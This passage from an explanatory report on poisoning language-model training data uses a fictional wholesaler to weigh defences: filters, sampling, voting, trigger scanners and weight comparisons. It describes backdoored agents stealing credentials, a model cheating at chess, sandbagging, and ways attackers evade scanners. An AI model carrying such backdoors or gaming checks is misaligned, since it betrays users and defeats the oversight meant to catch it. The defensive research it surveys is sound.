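| Harmful commands in unfamiliar projects (Syros and colleagues) | About 1,200 | About 3,600 | 84–95% |

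The clean examples in the last two rows include a harmless counterpart for each poisoned one, which taught the model to act only when the trigger was present. The difference between the two agent studies is probably due largely to their tests. Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents in the same kind of setting they had used for training, and an assistant that does the same few jobs every day is closer to that case.

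Probably nobody would buy a dataset that is one-quarter poisoned, but in the scenario Syros and colleagues studied, the attacker fine-tunes the model and publishes it, so the victim never sees the data. They found that a short round of reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage to the model's ordinary coding ability and left the backdoor intact. On one benchmark, the smaller model then scored higher than the clean original.

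The poisoned examples included reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the command. When the examples omitted this reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1 per cent or less. Someone reading the agent's reasoning could therefore catch the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced innocent-looking reasoning.

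Microsoft researchers gave companies a similar warning on November 12, 2026, in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which describes how poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two publications shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Training settings affect all these figures. When Sun and colleagues updated every weight in the model, their attack succeeded only 4.7 per cent of the time, compared with 43.1 per cent for LoRA, which trains a small add-on. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues' experiments showed that the learning rate has a large effect. Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable defence, since Boisvert and colleagues updated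 all the weights and their attack still succeeded almost every time.

### How a teacher model passes on poison

In distillation, a company trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It is popular because a strong model can write examples much more cheaply than people can. It can also spread poison, since the student learns the teacher's unwanted behaviors along with its skills. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which as few as 25 poisoned examples planted a bias that distillation then amplified.

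An attacker may be able to poison training data without having access to it. Boisvert and colleagues recorded a strong model's actions as it browsed websites and used tools, to create training data for a smaller model. Some of the pages and tools contained hidden instructions to leak information, and the strong model sometimes followed them. On the web task, other models filtered out recordings that looked poor, but 1,242 poisoned ones got through, or 2.3 per cent of the total.

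After training on these traces, the student obeyed the same hidden instructions 92 per cent of the time, up from 41 per cent before training. In the simulated shop, the rate rose from 17 to 100 per cent. A single prompt injection during data collection can thus become a lasting weakness in another model.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all these attacks, a sufficiently careful reader can find the poison in the text, but this is not true of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which researchers told a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned owls.

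The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same pretrained weights, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. Unrelated behaviours in a model depend on many of the same weights, so a change that makes the model prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by changing its weights in the same direction, which also makes it prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step.

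Two 2026 papers tested whether transfer requires a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that three animal preferences did not transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo) found some transfer between unrelated models, using much smaller models and many more training runs.

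Tang and colleagues found much weaker transfer when teacher and student did not share a base model. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the animal exceeded that of every comparable student trained on clean numbers. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student was affected in 97 per cent of runs, and affected students typically became 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the student was affected in 14 per cent of runs, with a typical rise of 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more hints than numbers can.

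*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to the fine-tuning method. But Tang and colleagues saw the effect in a small model when they updated all its weights, so switching away from LoRA won't reliably prevent it.

Number sequences can also transmit more worrying behaviour than a fondness for owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by hacking the game. Its student tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, up from 11 per cent before training.

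In both of those experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words, which carry more information than the finished text. Another version of the French experiment used only the text, but with 4.5 million sequences. A vendor who delivers ordinary text files also supplies only text. That restriction isn't much reassurance, because Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor was transmitted through about 105,000 lists of numbers.

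A buyer can reduce the risk by asking which model wrote the examples and then fine-tuning a model from a different family. This takes little effort if a suitable model exists. It doesn't protect against poison that is visible in the text, and the vendor may not know which model its writers used.

### Source records, signatures and duplicates

A source record states who wrote each example, when, and with what tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters it, and a digital signature links that fingerprint to the supplier. Hollin Supplies, the fictional wholesaler, can check the signature on its vendor's 25,000 examples to confirm that nobody altered the file on the way. But this check won't detect poison that one of the vendor's writers added before the vendor signed the file.

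*Agents of Chaos* (2026), an overview of attacks on AI agents, also concludes that signatures, hashes and similar records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. Source records are most useful after someone finds a bad example, because Hollin can then pull everything else by the same writer.

Removing duplicates catches an attacker who pastes in the same text hundreds of times, but it misses poisoned examples that are all different, which a language model can easily produce. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write a separate response for each poisoned example and had a second model score how natural it looked.

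Near-duplicates can be more revealing. Boisvert and colleagues made their poisoned web-browsing examples by copying clean ones, adding a hidden trigger to the page and changing the agent's action. A program that looked for almost identical situations with different actions might well have found these pairs, but one that simply deleted one example from each pair could have deleted the clean one. An attacker who expects such a check can write new examples instead, so it only catches attackers who copy existing ones.

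### Automatic filters

Automatic filters score each example and discard the suspicious ones. One simple type removes examples that a model predicts unusually poorly. Wrong labels are hard to predict, so in the 2023 instruction-tuning experiments this filter removed much of the poison, along with a moderate amount of clean data. It did not work against the altered reasoning that Chaudhari and colleagues wrote. They also had a language model check the reasoning for consistency, which caught some of the poison but only by discarding many clean examples.

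Boisvert and colleagues tested four filters built to recognise harmful content, and all four missed most of the poisoned traces from the simulated shop. Two caught none, one caught 4.3 per cent and one caught 7.8 per cent. The filter that caught 7.8 per cent also flagged 52 per cent of the harmless examples, because they contained addresses and card numbers, as shop data normally does.

The filter that caught 4.3 per cent of bad examples also wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of good ones. If it performed the same on Hollin's data, and 250 of the 50,000 examples were bad, it would catch about 11 of them and flag about 3,100 good ones. A reviewer would read nearly 300 good examples for each bad one, which is worse than picking examples at random.

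The same filter did much better when the poison contained an openly worded prompt injection. On the web data, it caught 69 per cent of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. More than 370 remained, above the 225 at which Boisvert and colleagues first saw any effect in that setting.

These filters look at one example at a time, and a single poisoned example can look reasonable. A poem that mentions 1997 isn't odd unless the same writer's other nine poems mention it too. Counting which words and recommendations appear unusually often for each supplier and task would suit this kind of poison better. This would be easy enough to try, although none of these studies tested it.

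### Reading a random sample

People can notice things that a filter wasn't built to look for, but they can't read everything. If a share p of the examples is bad and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 250 bad examples among 50,000, p is 0.5 per cent. The chance that 200 randomly chosen examples are all clean is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad example. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 600. At one a minute, that is ten hours' work, which is reasonable for a dataset that will shape answers for 500 staff.

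Sampling is impractical for very large datasets. If 250 of 100 million examples are bad, reading 10,000 gives only about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one. A 95 per cent chance would require reading about 1.2 million. The number of bad examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as a dataset grows, so the number a reviewer must read to find one grows with the dataset.

Smaller attacks are also harder to find. Ninety poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages. If Hollin's 50,000 examples included that many, a sample of 200 would contain at least one only 30 per cent of the time. The reviewer can improve the odds by sampling each supplier's data separately. If all 250 bad examples came from the vendor's 25,000, reading 200 from that half would raise the chance of seeing one from 63 to 87 per cent.

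All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad example they see. If the reviewer recognises only one in five, the 63 per cent chance falls to 18 per cent. Correctly labelled poison is designed to be hard to recognise, and reasoning traces are hard to check because they often run to thousands of tokens. Showing the reviewer several examples by the same writer together helps, since they may reveal a pattern that a single example doesn't. This doesn't help with numbers that carry a hidden preference, which look normal no matter how many the reviewer reads.

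### Training with and without a supplier's data

Hollin can also look for a vendor's influence in the model's behaviour by training one model on all 50,000 examples and another on everything except that vendor's, then comparing their answers to the same questions. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on about 1,000 examples took around half an hour each on one high-end GPU. At that rate, 50,000 examples would take about 25 hours.

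The comparison should be between a model trained on the full set and one trained on the same set without the vendor's data. Training on the vendor's data alone can make a backdoor look harmless, as Clarke and colleagues found with their lists of numbers. The random seed alone can also determine whether a model learns a backdoor, so a backdoor may appear in one pair of models but not in another.

Comparing overall scores can be misleading. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents did better than the untrained models they started from, and the altered reasoning datasets raised benchmark scores. A more useful test compares what the two models recommend on the tasks the vendor wrote examples for. If the model trained on the vendor's data recommends a certain cement supplier three times as often, Hollin should find out why.

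This method works best for a bias that shows up in ordinary use. It misses a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger, so a finished model needs its own tests for hidden triggers.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, used a related comparison to find subliminal traits without knowing what to look for. They took several datasets that one teacher had written for different tasks, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on each, and compared how the weights changed. They reasoned that a hidden trait should affect every copy in much the same way, while the skills learned would differ by task.

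For any direction of change v in the weights, they measured how far each copy had moved along it and calculated

ρ(v) = variance of these movements ÷ (their mean)²

A low value means that all the datasets pushed the model in that direction by a similar amount. The method estimates the most consistent direction, which the researchers then exaggerate. In their experiments, the models began to mention the hidden favourite animal in answers about other things. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance.

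The method always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. Egan and colleagues tested it only on animal preferences. A vendor that uses one model for everything could run this check more easily than its customers.

### Training separate models and taking a vote

None of these checks can guarantee that poison hasn't changed an answer. A company can get that guarantee, within limits, by dividing its examples into separate parts, training one model on each part, and giving users the answer that most of the models choose. Each example is in only one part, so it can affect only one model's vote.

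Suppose there are 50 parts, and 35 models say an invoice should be paid while 15 say it shouldn't. At worst, an attacker who corrupts one part turns a yes into a no, which narrows the gap of 20 votes by two. If c is the number of corrupted parts, the result is safe as long as

2c < 35 − 15

Nine corrupted parts would therefore still leave a majority of 26 to 24, whatever the poison was, but a tenth corrupted part could produce a tie. The guarantee applies to each answer separately and is weaker when the vote is closer. With a vote of 27 to 23, it covers only one corrupted part.

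The guarantee is weak because it depends on how many parts contain poisoned examples, and an attacker can spread examples across all of them. If Hollin divided its data at random, each part would get about five of 250 poisoned examples. All 50 models could then be affected, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The attack might still fail, because five examples per model is fewer than most of the backdoors in these experiments needed. In the simulated shop, for example, 40 had no effect. But Hollin could not count on the attack failing, because ten examples were enough to bias poems, and in one of the LoRA experiments five were enough to plant a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model.

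Putting all of one writer's examples in the same part makes the guarantee more useful, because that person can then corrupt only one vote, no matter how many bad examples they write. This depends on accurate records of who wrote each example, and it fails if one person writes under many names or if somebody at the vendor can edit everyone's work.

All 50 models also start from the same pretrained model. If that model already contains a backdoor, every vote may be wrong in the same way. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

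Voting adds computation mainly when people use the system, because each question needs 50 answers instead of one. The total amount of training is about the same, since 50 runs on 1,000 examples cover as much data as one run on 50,000. With LoRA, the models can share one copy of the main weights and keep only their small add-ons separate, which saves memory but not most of the computation. Each model also learns from just 2 per cent of the examples, so the answers are likely to be less accurate even without an attack.

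The answers also have to be easy to compare. Fifty models can vote on whether to pay an invoice, but not on a paragraph about travel expenses, because each will word it differently. Egan and colleagues describe consensus decoding, which combines models while they generate text. It can keep a hidden trait out of the output when only a minority of the datasets carry it, although the individual models still learn the trait.

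For Hollin, voting makes most sense for a few decisions where a wrong answer would be costly, such as approving a change to a supplier's bank details. It could divide its writers into five groups, accept only unanimous answers, and send everything else to a person. An attacker would have to corrupt all five groups to get a false change approved, but each decision would take five times as much computing as a single answer.

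## Testing a finished model for hidden triggers

A company that downloads a finished model usually can't see the data it was trained on. It can prompt the model and, if the developer has published the weights, examine them. A team that has fine-tuned its own model can also compare the result with the model it started from.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests miss hidden triggers because the tester doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years.

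The trigger may be a condition, such as a date, rather than a phrase. Pallakonda and colleagues built credential-stealing agents that worked normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. A poisoned 4-billion-parameter model lost about six points, which a buyer could easily attribute to ordinary fine-tuning. Safety benchmarks didn't distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones either. In the main test, the agents' replies never mentioned the theft, so reading them would not have exposed it.

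A tester can sometimes detect a backdoor without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested models with 21 opening phrases, one of which was the real trigger. Removing that phrase made no difference, because five similar ones remained. Also removing those five left only a weak signal. A list of likely triggers is therefore worth trying, but it works only if something on it resembles the real trigger.

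Another test that takes little compute is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At a temperature of 1.2, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents made the malicious call on 1.28 per cent of requests that lacked the trigger. At that rate, 300 ordinary requests would have a 98 per cent chance of producing at least one such call. Reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 0.66 per cent, which would reduce the chance to 86 per cent. The tester also needs a way to recognise a malicious call among hundreds of legitimate ones.

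### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for triggers in the text a model has memorised. It needs the model's files but not its training data. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain, it works in four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. Models often respond with memorised training examples, and backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
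2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups similar outputs, looks for short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
3. **Score the candidates.** It places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. **Try them out.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten.

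The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

γA + δH + ζD

where a lower value is more suspicious, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them, so A is low. H measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer.

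Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88 per cent. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found a working trigger for five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

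The scanner needs to recover only part of a trigger, because part of one can be enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

The scanner's fourth step also requires some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the similarity of the replies in the first task, used a code-analysis tool in the second, and weighted the score differently for each. A backdoor that subtly favoured one cement supplier might pass both checks, even if the scanner had found its trigger.

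In its announcement, Microsoft also says the scanner can't test models that customers reach only through an online service, and that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and not as a "silver bullet".

Some backdoors may also leave weaker traces than the ones in these tests. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers planted during pretraining that switched a model's language. Three to six of the ten attention components most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing a language normally.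 A backdoor that shares so many components with ordinary behaviour may be harder to recognise from its attention pattern.

### Searching for the planted reply

The BAIT scanner, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, looks for the attacker's planted reply rather than the trigger. If a model has been trained to give a fixed reply, each token of that reply makes the next unusually likely. BAIT therefore tries different first tokens and looks for a sentence that follows with unusually high probability.

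Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own poisoned models. It detected 92 per cent of the Phi-4-mini models, 77 per cent of the Llama models and 43 per cent of the small Qwen-based models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 100, 83 and 67 per cent. BAIT takes longer on models with larger vocabularies, and its runs on one family did not finish within 24 hours. These figures come from the developers of the competing scanner, and every model in the comparison had the kind of fixed reply that BAIT requires.

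*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. BAIT missed it, either finding nothing or returning an unrelated sentence. Another test, STRIP, adds text to a prompt and checks whether the model's answers become unusually uniform. It detected the backdoor only when the added text happened to push the prompt past the attacker's chosen length.

### Looking at a model's activations

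Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. A triggered prompt often produces an unusual pattern of activations, even before the model starts its response. Researchers usually report how well a detector separates triggered from ordinary prompts as an AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

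In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested had an AUROC above 0.94 for a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. Methods based on activations did worse when the trigger depended on context. The paper's own method, which doesn't use activation patterns, perfectly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, even on a model trained to disguise its activations.

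*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, using features extracted from activations. But some of the features that detected the trigger didn't control the behaviour, so a detector may find a reliable sign of the backdoor without finding its cause.

High scores like these are most relevant to monitoring a model in use. The researchers tested with prompts that they knew contained the trigger. A buyer inspecting a new model has no such prompts, and even a perfect detector will find nothing if none of the test prompts contains the trigger.

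Haselhorst and colleagues partly avoid this problem by fine-tuning a clean reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference model never learns the hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts that contain the trigger, and often on related ones.

One test model produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The Harry Potter group ranked first, although its prompts didn't express an obsession and so didn't set off the backdoor. The ranking would have given an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger a good idea of which subject to investigate.

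Across eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Near misses also stood out in six models, but in the other two they scored less than one standard deviation above normal. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related subjects, so this method would probably not lead an auditor to it.

An attacker can train a model to keep its activations close to the reference. In the strongest version of this attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13 per cent of the intended prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on only one backdoor, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

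### Comparing the weights with the base model

If the original model is available, a tester can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned one:

ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

ΔW, the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including ordinary skills. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) splits ΔW into its strongest directions and converts each into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of one of these lists.

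Researchers tested several methods on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model, across 12 settings. The best method ranked a word describing the planted behaviour in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to read 16 lists for every layer and decide which words were suspicious.

Attackers can evade this comparison of weights by reordering a model's internal units, which changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. Comparing the two models' activations or outputs still works then, but it fails if the attacker penalised the model during training for favouring the backdoor's words on ordinary prompts. No method withstood both attacks, so a careful tester would compare both weights and behaviour.

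Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger itself by measuring how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token. The raw scores are almost useless, because two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model ranked the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes:

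z = (score − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation

The token with the highest z was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, which were tested in small models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar also found that an attacker could defeat the method completely by adding its score to the training objective as a penalty, and that the backdoor still worked every time.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. Their trigger-finding method ranked the trigger as highly in these harmless models as in poisoned ones. A tester who finds a suspicious phrase must therefore still check whether it changes the model's behaviour.

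| Method | What the tester needs | Result | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked training text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | Caught 41 of 47 models | Poison the model hasn't memorised |
| Search for a planted reply (Shen and colleagues) | The model's word probabilities | Caught 43–92% in three model families | Triggers based on input length |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights and a clean reference model | Triggered prompts stood out in 8 of 8 models | Arbitrary triggers that no test prompt contains |
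| Words from weight changes (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The weights of both models | Found the behaviour in 11 of 12 settings | Reordered internal units |
| Trigger from weight changes (Khilar) | Both sets of weights and about five clean fine-tunes | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models | A penalty added during training |

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model reveals only what changed during fine-tuning. Hollin Supplies could use this comparison to look for the effects of poisoned data from its vendor. The comparison would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because that backdoor would be in both sets of weights.

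### Blind exercises

Researchers who build both the backdoor and the detector can unintentionally tune one to suit the other. Khilar reduced this risk by fixing the detection procedure in writing before creating the triggers used to test it. A stricter approach is to have one team plant a behaviour and another look for it.

Public competitions test for hidden triggers on a larger scale, with less encouraging results. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, according to Khilar, methods that searched for triggers by gradually adjusting the input found only about a sixth of them on Pythia models (a recall of about 0.16). The organisers called this comparable to choosing sentences at random. In TrojAI, another large testing programme, analysing weights worked best on smaller models and much less well on large, complex ones.

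Blind exercises have also included behaviour that has no trigger phrase. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025), covered concealed goals, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covered models that deliberately underperform on tests. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

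Better scanners can't detect every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable by any test that uses a realistic amount of computing, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

Their first result concerns testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker builds a signature check into the model, so that an input with a valid signature gets the answer the attacker chose. To find the backdoor by trying inputs, a tester would have to forge a signature.

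The second result covers testers who can also see the weights and the training data. Here the attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but secretly controls the random numbers used in training. The proof applies to particular methods that learn from randomly generated features, including some simple two-layer networks. It also depends on certain mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe.

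The second proof doesn't cover transformers, the much more complicated networks behind today's language models, but these models may still be vulnerable to cryptographic backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which researchers wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. A malicious publisher could do the same before uploading a model.

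An attacker who can only supply poisoned examples has less freedom. Kaneko argues that if training on those examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, the trigger rule must be learnable from examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could then learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker could not plant a rule too hard for that defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on number sequences. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, attackers' models recognised it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent. When the trigger used a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

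This argument is little practical help to a buyer, who has no labelled examples of the trigger and may not know that one exists. It also assumes that the attacker influences the model only through the answers attached to the poisoned examples, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can tailor the training inputs to a secret key or edit the weights. For Hollin, the argument suggests that cryptography doesn't protect an ordinary poisoner at the data vendor, but the firm can't use it to work out where to look.

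### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90 per cent of poisoned models but also flags 2 per cent of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, the scanner would catch 90 of the 100 poisoned ones and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, which is about 22 false alarms for each poisoned model it catches.

In general, if p is the share of models that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is really poisoned is

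pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

In this example, the chance that a flagged model is poisoned is 4.3 per cent. An alarm therefore justifies investigating the model but not accusing its publisher. If there were already good reason to suspect the model, and 1 in 10 such models was poisoned, the chance would be 83 per cent.

A second scanner can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would flag 81 of the 90 poisoned models and only about 40 of the 1,998 clean ones. Two scanners that look for the same sign probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second should use a different method. A candidate trigger is the most useful finding, because the tester can try it and confirm that the model is poisoned if the phrase reliably produces harmful behaviour.

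Microsoft's 13 clean models are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. In this example, even the lower rate would mean roughly one false alarm for each true one.

### What to do after a clean scan

With the same figures, the scanner would pass 97,912 models, of which 10 would be poisoned. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800. But this assumes that the scanner catches 90 per cent of all backdoors. If half the poisoned models had a type of backdoor that the scanner couldn't detect, 55 poisoned models would pass, and the chance would be about 1 in 1,800.

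A clean scan is good evidence against the kinds of backdoor that researchers have tested the scanner on, in models of similar size. It is weak evidence against triggers that depend on the date or the length of the input, and no evidence against a well-made cryptographic backdoor. An attacker who knows which scanner a company uses can also train a model to evade it, as Khilar showed.

The result also applies only to the weights Hollin scanned. Hollin retrains its assistant every month, so it would need to scan each new version. It should also record a hash of the scanned file and check that the assistant uses that file.

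A model can behave differently in another setting even if its weights haven't changed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that testing a model in a chat window doesn't show that it is safe to use as an agent, where a particular tool or email might be the trigger.

A company can partly make up for these gaps by checking the agent's actions. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each one before it runs. A small, fast classifier examines every call, and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones in the context of the conversation. In a test of about 10,000 calls, the monitor caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls used the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle a different attack.

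For Hollin, a clean scan would be a reasonable basis for letting the assistant answer questions about holiday pay, but not for letting it change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval.

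## Learning from user ratings and conversations

A company that buys training data can at least ask the vendor who wrote it. When a company trains on its users' ratings and chats instead, anyone with an account can contribute to the training data. At Hollin Supplies, the account holders are 500 staff, while the largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

### How a rating becomes training data

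The simplest way to learn from users is to copy good conversations into the next fine-tuning set. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more useful for preference tuning. Companies can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict ratings and use its predictions to adjust the main model, or they can adjust the main model directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a direct method that uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), another direct method, needs only single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

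Ratings are usually mixed with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process that also rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe. The weight the company gives each signal shapes how the model behaves, so the same set of ratings could matter far more in one update than in another.

Companies can also treat what people do as a rating. For example, they can count it as approval when a programmer accepts a line of code that a model suggested.

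### Which providers train on chats

Most large providers train on consumer chats unless the user objects. Stanford University (2025) reported on a comparison of privacy policies at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2026, all six could train on what people type by default, according to *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Anthropic used to require users to opt in, but *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that it switched to an opt-out model. Google announced in July 2026 that it would also train on photos and other files people upload through Search unless they opt out, according to *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (Axios, 2026).

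Opting out of training often doesn't cover conversations that a user rates. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a similar exception, and feedback can include the previous 24 hours of chats. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. Anyone who wants to influence a model therefore has a good reason to rate its answers.

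A company with permission to train on a chat may not use it, and companies rarely publish how much weight they give each rating. Business customers usually have different terms. OpenAI, for example, doesn't train on their data by default, so their staff can't easily affect the public model. Hollin, however, chose to retrain on its own staff's ratings, so it has to provide its own safeguards.

### Products that retrain within hours

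Most providers release a new model every few months, but some coding tools learn from their users much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests code as people type. The feature handled more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing each new version and collecting data on it took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In a simplified version of their method, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

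0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model learns to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The resulting version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts them into rewards, updates the model's weights, and tests and releases the result. This cycle can repeat as often as every five hours. Smaller firms can do something similar. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source set-up that uses accepted and rejected suggestions directly to update the model.

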